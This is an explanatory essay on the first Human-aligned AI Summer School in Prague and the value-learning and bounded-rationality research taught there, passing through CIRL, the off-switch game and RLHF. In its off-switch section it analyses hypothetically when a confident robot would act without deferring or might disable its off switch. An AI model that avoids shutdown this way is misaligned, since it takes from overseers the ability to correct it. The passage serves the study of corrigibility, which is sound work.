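# The first Human-aligned AI Summer School, Prague, August 2018

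## How the school came about and who took part

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a short course in Prague on technical AI alignment, the mathematics and engineering of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It first met from 2 to 5 August 2018. Its organisers came from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), a mostly volunteer group. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how they can do the most good. Researchers lectured to around 30 students on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, the theory of what an agent is, decision-making with limited information and computing power, and ways to stop an agent from doing damage that its task does not require.

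The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) held the school because there was too little teaching in AI safety. Its strategy for 2018 described AI safety as a young field with few institutions, in which most beginners had to learn the basics "without textbooks or teachers". This was a slight overstatement, since a few opportunities to be taught did exist. Daniel Filan, one of the school's lecturers, had spent part of that June and July at the AI Summer Fellows Program, where he discussed alignment with people at the start of their careers. CZEA wanted such an opportunity in Central Europe, to get people with a general quantitative education, in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, into research sooner.

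### From an abandoned workshop to a school

Members of the Prague community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, founded CZEA in the second half of 2016. Their first large project was a conference, EAGxPrague 2016, which drew 122 participants. After the conference, the association had about 15 members.

The summer school was the organisers' second attempt at an AI event. They had planned an AI safety workshop on academic premises for the summer of 2017. Its speakers would have included people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and academics working on nearer-term problems such as adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered by an attacker to fool a model. The organisers could not find the right academic partner. Several senior researchers were interested but busy with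 their own grants and research groups. The organisers then had the chance to bring the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that teaches techniques for clearer thinking, to Prague that October, and they worked on that instead.

Holding CFAR workshops beforehand probably helped CZEA organize the summer school. The first workshop filled so quickly that CZEA added another, and the two had 60 participants in total. CFAR's staff taught and CZEA did everything else, so by the end of 2017 CZEA had a team with practice in running an international course. By then, at least seven participants were working on AI safety or changing careers to do so.

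The workshops also brought in money for staff. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who was distributing the proceeds of a donor lottery (donors pool their gifts, and a draw decides which of them directs the total), gave CZEA a grant to hire a full-time coordinator in 2018. The association badly needed one, as its chairman, Jan Kleňha, had worked for it about half-time in 2017 for almost no income and left in October for a paid job elsewhere. CZEA's members concluded in the 2018 strategy that one person working full time achieves more than ten people who each give a tenth of their time.

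They called the planned event a "School of AGI Safety" and expected it to be their biggest research initiative of the year. They wrote that its success would depend on members' spare time and the funding they could find. They estimated that carrying out all their 2018 projects in full would require CZK 500,000, roughly €20,000 at the time, and the equivalent of three people working full time. That sum covered community meetings, Czech translations and charity evaluations as well as the school, and the strategy has no separate budget for the school.

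CZEA argued for Prague mainly on cost. Czech wages were lower than in the countries where effective altruism began, so CZEA reasoned that its members could do more good through skilled work, research and organisation than by donating. A very good mathematician or computer scientist with a doctorate might earn as little as €800 a month. Conferences cost much less to hold in Prague than in Berlin or London. The city had flights to many British airports and was four or five hours by car or bus from much of Germany. CZEA's organisers thought even a purely British event would be cheaper to hold in Prague, because the saving on the venue would exceed the airfares.

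They gave no venue prices to support this argument, so it is hard to say how large the saving was. The reasoning is plausible, but it only addresses where to hold a course, not the shortage of teachers. CZEA had to look abroad for teachers.

### A school and a research camp

The event followed the usual format of an academic summer school, with about 15 hours of talks, a panel discussion, coffee breaks and social events. It set aside little time for participants' own research. A university backed it, so CZEA had evidently gained the kind of academic support it had lacked the year before.

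Two months later, from 4 to 14 October, Prague hosted AI Safety Camp, which shared many organisers and participants with the school but worked very differently. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, and her co-author wrote in their report on its first edition, held in Gran Canaria that April, that it "is not a summer school" and has no teachers. Participants propose research questions, form small teams around the most popular ones, prepare together online for several weeks and then spend ten days on the work, with the eventual goal of writing a paper. The organisers expected each team to have enough combined knowledge to do research from the first day. For Gran Canaria, they accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, and four of those accepted could not come.

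Both formats responded to a shortage of experts who could train newcomers. Linsefors and her co-author called this shortage a bottleneck that the camp should relieve, and they found that many senior researchers replied slowly when asked to advise a team. The camp took little of the experts' time, since it had no lectures and asked them only for occasional advice. At the school, a few experts lectured to everyone at once. A mathematics student new to the field's basic models could have followed the school's lectures in August but would have struggled at the camp in October.

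The announcement of the October camp also drew an objection that applies equally to the school. A critic asked why money that donors had meant for effective charity should pay for such an event when European research councils already fund risky projects and universities already look for talent. Defenders replied that applying for public money would take the organisers more time than so small a sum was worth, and that the largest private funder in the field was too big to bother with grants of that size. This explains the choice of funder but doesn't show whether the money did more good than it would have done elsewhere. That case was easier to make for the camp than for the school. Within about a month of Gran Canaria, the camp's organisers could point to one team with new funding and at least two people who had changed their career plans, while a course of lectures has no comparable results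 to count.

### Lecturers, organisers and attendees

Talks by four lecturers are on record, and all four came from outside the Czech Republic. Filan worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI (2018) reported a month later that he spoke about learning a person's goals from behaviour and about planning in hierarchies of tasks, and that he sat on the panel. Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, gave two talks on agent foundations, theoretical research on what it means for an agent to reason and decide well. Daniel Braun, of Ulm University in Germany, presented a theory of bounded rationality, which is decision-making with limited information and computation. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind in London, lectured on side effects, which are disruptions an agent causes in its environment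 that its task does not require.

The field was small, and the same people took part in several of its projects. MIRI reported its part in the school in the same newsletter in which it announced that Krakovna had become one of its research advisers. She had also been among the senior researchers who commented on proposals from the teams in Gran Canaria.

The organisers are easier to identify as a group than individually. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism listed Jan Kulveit as the organiser of its Prague group, so he was likely a leader of the school too, though the listing concerns the association's general work. Tomáš Gavenčiak received a grant to organise a later edition.

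The figure of 30 students comes from CHAI's account of Filan's talks. It counts the people he spoke to, so total attendance may have been somewhat higher. Jaime Sevilla, who was finishing a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science, attended at the end of a three-week trip. In *EA Tourism*, his post about the trip, he wrote that he had met Filan, Demski and Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the school, and that it had helped him think about what to do after graduating. He had just spent a week trying game theory research on his own, without results. He was close to the kind of student CZEA had in mind, one who was good at mathematics and interested but had no supervisor. Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

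Michaël Trazzi, another attendee, wrote the fullest account of the lectures. He wrote it from memory within about a week, and warned readers that it was incomplete and recorded only what he remembered and thought he had understood. He apologised for leaving out some talks altogether. He also left out the panel and agentmodels.org, an online textbook on writing programs that simulate how agents make decisions, which CHAI lists among Filan's subjects. He admitted that he and several others came away from Demski's first talk unsure what its point had been.

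However, Trazzi thanked Filan for comments on the text, so a lecturer had looked at it, which matters most for the parts about Filan's own talks. (He also thanked a Jaime Molina, very probably Jaime Sevilla, whose second surname is Molina.) Trazzi's summary is therefore good evidence of which subjects came up but weaker evidence of how the lecturers argued for them, especially where the mathematics was hard. On the funding site Manifund, Trazzi later listed a project about California's place in the debate over who gets to shape AI.

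### The model behind the lectures

Filan's and Krakovna's lectures drew on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In a simple model of a person heating a room, the states are "cold" and "warm", and each hour the person can run the heater or leave it off. If the room is cold and the heater is on, the chance that the room is warm an hour later might be 0.9. (The word "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) A reward function gives a number to each state or action, such as +3 for an hour in a warm room and −1 for an hour of heating. A policy is a rule that says which action to take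 in each state, such as "run the heater only when the room is cold". The best policy has the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀ is the reward in the first hour, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function of a person who worries more about the bill might assign −20 to an hour of heating, and the best policy may well be to leave the heater off.

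### Later editions

The school continued after its first summer. In 2019 the organiser of a free introductory workshop in Blackpool used *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* to direct readers who wanted "something more advanced" to the Prague school. CZEA had planned the school for people who had no other way into the field, and a year later it was already the next step after a beginners' course.

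The third edition was also planned to be much larger. The grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $110,000 for Gavenčiak from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects. The fund approved the grant in March 2022 for a four-day school that summer with 150 participants, or about $730 a place. The planned audience was about five times the one Filan described in 2018, and the grant was more than four times what CZEA had then thought it needed for all its projects in a year.

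A fourth school followed in July 2024 and a fifth in July 2025. The speakers listed in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who was to speak remotely, Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, and two Prague researchers, Vojta Kovařík of the Czech Technical University and Kulveit, by then at Charles University. Kulveit had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute since the first school and, according to his staff biography at PAIR, a summer programme on AI and rationality for young people, now led a Prague research group called Alignment of Complex Systems. In 2018 CZEA had planned to look into founding an institution in Prague for research on AI safety and other long-term risks.

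Anna Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Kovařík and Kulveit announced the sixth school in May 2026, for 13 to 16 July. Its programme, set out in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026), has little in common with that of 2018. It covers the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, methods for understanding what goes on inside such models, and what alignment means for a society of people, institutions and AI systems. One strand re-examines each of the classical arguments for AI risk in light of ten years of evidence. The organisers still invited talented students, but they now assumed that all participants would already understand current machine learning.

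## Learning what people want from what they do

Filan lectured on value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do or say instead of writing it down by hand. Trazzi's summary covers most of the lecture's ideas in a sentence or two, with few examples, so the details have to come from the underlying papers. The summary begins with alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning.

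An ambitious value learner works out someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives the example of a system that could go on pursuing a person's goals after they had died. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals a person has now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

Christiano thought it was unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and in many such cases he doubted that there was any single thing a person wanted. The narrow problem looks easier, but solving it may not be enough, because a very capable machine will make plans that no human would have thought of. Christiano replied that people also have instrumental goals, like keeping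 effective control of their AI systems, and a narrow learner could pursue those with all its ingenuity. He acknowledged that this only works if the machine learns a robust concept of "control".

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the many reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If a person runs the heater only when the room is cold, rewards of +3 for warmth and −1 for heating may explain this, but so would +6 and −2. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every policy is then equally good. Or the person may not care about warmth and just want to stop the pipes from freezing.

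Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed this ambiguity in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It usually remains even if the observer knows the whole policy. This does little harm if a robot only has to copy the person in the same room, but it matters once circumstances change. For example, someone who turned the heater on to protect the pipes would leave it off if the pipes were drained.

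People also make mistakes, so an observer needs a model of how often they choose badly. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational rule, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. α is how much the observer trusts the person's judgement. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best action.

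Suppose a commuter can take route A or route B, and an observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, A is worth 1 to the commuter and B is worth 0, and under the second the values are reversed. With α = 1, the first hypothesis gives route A a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the second gives it 0.27. If the commuter takes A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.73. A second choice of A raises it to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 0.88. With α = 3, a single choice of A would raise it to 0.95, so the conclusion depends a good deal on how rational the observer assumes the commuter to be.

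In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied this reasoning to whole reward functions. The probability of a reward function after watching someone is proportional to its prior probability times exp(αΣQ), where ΣQ is the sum of the values of the actions the person took. Finding the Q values takes the most computation, because the observer has to solve a new Markov decision process to find the best policy for each candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this computation by moving in small steps between neighbouring candidates and repairing the last best policy instead of starting again. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards much better than Ng and Russell's. Trazzi wrote that Bayesian IRL "does not work in practice", which is too strong for problems of that size but probably fair for much larger ones.

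Trazzi's other method, maximum-entropy IRL, assigns probabilities to whole paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives each path a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f counts the path's features, such as miles of interstate or the number of left turns, and θ holds the weight on each feature. The algorithm adjusts θ until the model's average feature counts match those of the observed human paths. Many distributions over paths would match them, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which favors particular paths no more than the data require.

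They tried it on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain was modest, but the problem had hundreds of times as many states as Ramachandran and Amir's largest. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called a later version of the method the most popular form of IRL.

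### Why a person should teach

All of this assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, but standard IRL doesn't account for such teaching.

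"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game for two players, a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both earn more if the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without separate instructions to do so.

In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this learns only that θ is below 0.5,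 so its average estimate is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values the two items about equally and makes 50 of both, worth 50. When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot did better on every measure when the simulated human chose demonstrations to be informative than when the human collected as much reward as possible, even though the robot still interpreted the informative demonstrations as attempts to collect reward. The team concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way, even when the robot is programmed to assume that they are only doing the task well.

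The game simplifies a lot. Its optimal solution assumes that the human and robot can agree in advance on how to read each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible in reality. The game also assumes that the human's preferences are fixed. Hadfield-Menell described this as the simplest possible assumption in the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

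### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same team of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses this setting to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Being off is worth 0. The robot aims to benefit the human but does not know what the action is worth to her.

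Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot defers to a rational human, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Deferring does better because her decision gives the robot information about what she wants. The team proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

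The result weakens when the human errs. If she makes the wrong call with probability ε, deferring in this example yields 0.6 − ε, so the robot should defer only while ε is below 0.4, which is the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. The robot therefore defers as long as she is the better judge. A Boltzmann-rational human with α = 1 errs 27% of the time here, and the robot still does better by deferring to her. But a robot that is 90% sure the action is good gets 0.8 by acting and only 0.63 by deferring to the same human, so it will act without her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

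For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the team derived a general formula for the advantage of deferring:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours deference, and confidence works against it.

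A robot that is too uncertain is of little use. In this game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation. CHAI (2020) made uncertainty about human preferences part of its "new model for AI", and wrote that machines built on it would let people switch them off. The toddler example suggests that this claim needs a condition about who holds the switch.

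### When the designer forgets something

People sometimes write down a reward function that leaves something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover, and drives straight through it.

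The remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. The robot assumes that the better a function's resulting behaviour serves her true goals on the maps she had in mind, the more likely she is to write that function. Those maps had no lava, so a function that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour on them as one that ignored it, and the robot has to consider both possible. To be cautious, it samples reward functions that fit the evidence and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, which goes around the lava.

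This worked reliably in small grid worlds where the robot could tell terrain types apart. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, but results were much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the familiar types. A significant drawback is that the robot avoids everything unforeseen, including, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. Defining "worst" also requires a reference point. If the designers set the zero of the reward scale carelessly, the robot can prefer an action only because it happens to score zero.

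The paper's suggested solution was to let the robot ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), which appeared a month after the school, described a system that asked the designer to compare candidate reward functions, choosing the questions that would be most informative. The system substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

### Five objections

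Trazzi also listed five reasons not to work on value learning, one of which was that it is still inefficient. For example, the standard way of solving the cooperative game took exponentially more computation as the number of possible rewards grew. Two months before the school, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from that computation by using the fact that the human already knows the reward. Ordinary research seems able to reduce this inefficiency, and the taxi study had already shown IRL working at the scale of a city.

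The dependence on a model of human rationality is harder to deal with. Someone who loses a chess game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and the moves alone cannot settle which. One might hope that the simpler explanation is usually right, but the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the bad news. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to add detail to them by hand or to learn them from data. The best reply is that a model does not have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate worked out precisely how far a person's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferences about reward go wrong. This tells researchers how much error they can tolerate, but they still have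 to find out how people actually behave. (The next section covers one way in which people depart from the Boltzmann-rational rule.)

A learner can also fail because the true reward function is not among the candidates it considers. Early methods mostly used weighted sums of hand-picked features. If the robot in the lava example saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants. The obvious answer is to consider richer families of functions. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used neural networks, and Mindermann and colleagues could infer non-linear rewards from questions about linear ones. But with more candidates, more of them will fit the same behaviour, which makes it harder to identify the right one.

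Others at the time thought different problems more urgent, such as how to describe an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) found that several research agendas included getting a system to work towards the right goals among their concerns, alongside reliability, security and whether an agent would cooperate when people tried to correct it. That supports working on several problems at once but is little help in deciding which should come first. Christiano had argued that effective narrow value learning would make even a superintelligent system much simpler to control, though he admitted that nobody understood the connection well.

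The last objection is that real behaviour has no clear boundaries between actions. In a football match, an action could be a step, a pass or a whole attack, and the choice changes the inference. Ziebart and colleagues described three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model of separate choices at each junction gives the third route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while their own model, which scores whole paths, gives each route a third. Scoring whole paths therefore removes one arbitrary effect of how the observer divides up behaviour. Most of the objection remains, because the observer still has to decide which paths a footballer was choosing between.

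### Comparing instead of demonstrating

By 2018 researchers could also learn a reward function by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they preferred. No record shows a lecture on this method at the school. CHAI did not list it among Filan's subjects, and Trazzi did not mention it, although he left out some talks. Gavenčiak, who organised a later edition of the school, planned to cover it in a seminar talk in Prague the following April. The talk did not take place, but his reading list is still in *Deep Learning Seminar, Summer 2018/19* (2019), on the website of ÚFAL, a Charles University institute.

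The list includes the method's best-known paper, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes three processes that run in a loop. The agent acts under its current policy and improves it by ordinary reinforcement learning. People look at pairs of short clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict their answers. It gives each clip a total score, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

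exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2))

With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the answers people gave as likely as possible. According to ÚFAL, fewer than 1,000 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

The formula is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, for a choice between two clips, so the worry about how people make mistakes still applies. But two of Trazzi's other objections are much weaker here. The person chooses between exactly two options, so the alternatives are known, and the learner does not have to solve a new decision process for every candidate reward.

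Three months after the school, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme for alignment based on learning rewards from users' feedback. With language models, people give this feedback by comparing two answers to the same request. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers use it in the later stages of training, a subject on the 2026 school's programme. In autumn 2024 a Stanford course description said that learning from human preferences was "credited with advancing the state of the art in language modeling". IRL is still part of robotics, and Oh teaches the maximum-entropy method in *Robot Learning*. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the assumptions behind preference methods often do not hold in practice, and describes continuing research on aligning a model with populations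 whose values differ.

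## How limited agents decide, and agents that are part of their world

Filan's lecture on value learning relied heavily on the Boltzmann-rational rule, which researchers often use simply because it is convenient. Daniel Braun gave a reason for the rule in his lecture: if thinking uses up an agent's resources and the agent does the right amount of it, the agent will choose exactly as the rule describes. Trazzi's notes on Braun's lecture are brief and refer readers to a few pages of *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015).

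### The price of a decision

The paper models thinking as a search. An agent draws options at random from a large set B until one falls in a smaller target set A. If A makes up an eighth of B, this takes eight draws on average. Ortega and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that depends only on this probability, rises as the target gets rarer, and adds up when the agent narrows the options in stages. Only a logarithm fits:

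C(A | B) = −(1/β) log Pr(A | B)

With β = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the target above costs 3, or 1 for each time the agent halves the set.

Usually an agent doesn't rule options out completely but only changes their odds. It starts from a default distribution Q, such as its habits, and moves to a new distribution P. The information cost of this move is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero if nothing changes. If U(x) is the utility of option x, meaning its value to the agent, the agent should pick the P that maximises

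Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) KL(P‖Q)

A smaller β penalizes thinking more heavily. Physicists call an expression of the same form free energy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, had derived the trade-off by treating a decision-maker as a physical machine that changes state when it computes.

To find the best P, let P*(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The expression above then equals (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P‖P*). The first term does not depend on P, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when P = P*, so the agent should choose P*. If the default Q is uniform, it cancels out and P* is the Boltzmann-rational rule, with β in place of the α used earlier.

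With an even default and two options worth 1 and 0, like the commuter's routes earlier, the agent again picks the better one with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. At β = 1 (with natural logarithms), the penalty for thinking is 0.11, which reduces the expected value from 0.73 to 0.62. Choosing without thought would yield 0.5. Always picking the better option would carry a penalty of 0.69 and leave 0.31, so at this β the agent does better by risking a mistake.

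The default matters a lot when inferring preferences. A person who by default takes the worse option nine times out of ten still takes it 77% of the time at β = 1, and an observer who assumed an even default would conclude that she prefers it. The default also helps with the objection that behaviour has no clear boundaries between actions. Under the plain Boltzmann-rational rule, listing the worse option twice cuts the chance of the better one from 0.73 to 0.58. If the two copies share the original default probability of 0.5, the chance stays at 0.73. The observer no longer has to divide up behaviour correctly, but does have to know the person's default.

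### Does the cost match real computation?

An old objection to theories of this kind is that weighing utility against the effort of thinking is a harder problem than ignoring that effort, and solving it takes effort too. Ortega and colleagues replied that the agent never has to do the weighing. It can draw an option from its default, accept it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available, and otherwise draw again. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. This gives 0.73 again, after about one and a half draws on average. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", or settling for something good enough. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options, so the method still works with a million of them. But the agent needs to know roughly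 what the best option is worth.

The information cost grows with the logarithm of the expected number of random draws, so 10 bits correspond to about 1,000 draws and 20 bits to about a million. It doesn't measure time, because a search that exploits some structure can be much faster than random drawing. Finding one name among 1,000 yields about 10 bits of information whether or not the list is sorted, but it takes about 10 comparisons if the list is sorted and about 500 on average if it isn't. Ortega and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how their cost related to computing time and memory.

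Gottwald and Braun gave a partial answer in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019). They built decisions out of small steps, each of which moves some probability from a less likely option to a likelier one, and allowed any measure of the resources used that rises with every step. Many measures meet this condition, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only one for which deciding in stages always takes the same resources as deciding all at once. Under a broad family of others, deciding in stages can take less. They suggested that the divergence may be the part of the resource use that no strategy can remove, though they left the general question open. The Boltzmann-rational rule is therefore best understood as a standard for an efficient agent, and a particular brain or computer may fall well short of it.

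### People who plan in hierarchies

Filan's second subject was planning in stages, which people have a reason to do if it can take less effort. For example, someone crossing a city first chooses between walking, a taxi and the bus, and works out the details later. Hierarchical reinforcement learning represents these routines as "options". An option consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that stops after one step. The value of an option is the reward the agent collects while it runs plus the discounted value of the state where it ends, so the standard methods for solving a Markov decision process still work.

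Cundy and Filan (2018) applied this to value learning in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the month before the school. The person in their model chooses among routines, called options, by the Boltzmann-rational rule, which they justified using Ortega and Braun's theory. She may take a taxi because taxis have served her well, without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be faster. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could then conclude that she likes sitting in taxis. An observer sees her actions but not the options behind them, so the algorithm lists every sequence of options that could have produced those actions and adds up their probabilities under each candidate reward function.

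They first tried it on a simulated taxi driver who carried a passenger between landmarks on a 5×5 grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, except that the driver could enter up to five cells without penalty, and the algorithm had to infer which cells these were. The driver had routines for reaching cells near the landmarks, such as a workplace next to one of them, so its routes were sensible but not always the best. After five journeys, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gave the true reward function a probability below 0.03. The hierarchical version gave it 0.55, even though it was given only 16 places to which the driver's routines might lead. When the algorithm was given the routines themselves, the probability of the true reward function stayed high as journeys were added, while under the standard method it kept falling. This was an easy test, because the driver planned exactly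 as the model assumed.

The other test used thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given a player's first few clicks, the model had to pick the target from two articles equally far from the player's current page. Cundy and Filan gave their simulated player routines for reaching the most visited pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", and found that about 150 routines fitted the data best. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. An earlier model with hand-built features did better. The gain is small, but the data came from real people and the model used only the links. One weakness is that they left out games in which the player used the back button, where people most visibly correct their mistakes.

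So far the method works only in small settings, because the number of option sequences to check grows exponentially with the number of places that routines can lead to. Searching over possible sets of routines is even harder, and was not feasible for Wikispeedia.

### Preference or mistake?

Cundy and Filan could separate the driver's habits from its preferences because they had specified in advance what a habit looks like. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that an observer without any such specification could learn almost nothing about an agent's preferences.

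They described a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Suppose someone runs the heater only when the room is cold. She may want warmth and plan well. She may want to be cold and plan so badly that she always picks the worst action. Or she may want nothing and run the heater by reflex. Watching her in new circumstances will not show which explanation is right, because each can match whatever she does.

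When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning "wants warmth and plans well" into "wants cold and plans terribly" takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The reflex explanation is close to the shortest possible, since it contains her behaviour and hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad each one was.

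The argument is incomplete because they proved that the silly explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one that fits, but only conjectured that the sensible one is longer. They supported the conjecture with evidence that people and cultures disagree about what is rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but the designer would then be choosing the answer in advance.

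Braun's theory suggests another reply. If many biases are good uses of limited computation, an observer could rule out planners that make no sense as ways of using it. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Asking people what they want doesn't settle the matter either, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and can change with the order of the questions.

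They gave the best reply themselves. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine might need only a few of these, such as the assumption that a detour past the driver's workplace is a habit, not a preference. Value learning may therefore still work, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and more data on behaviour will not show whether they chose well.

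### Can preferences reveal beliefs?

Abram Demski's first talk raised a similar problem for agents that make no mistakes. It was about his post from that summer, *Probability is real and value is complex* (Demski, 2018), which credits the idea to his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant and to an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov.

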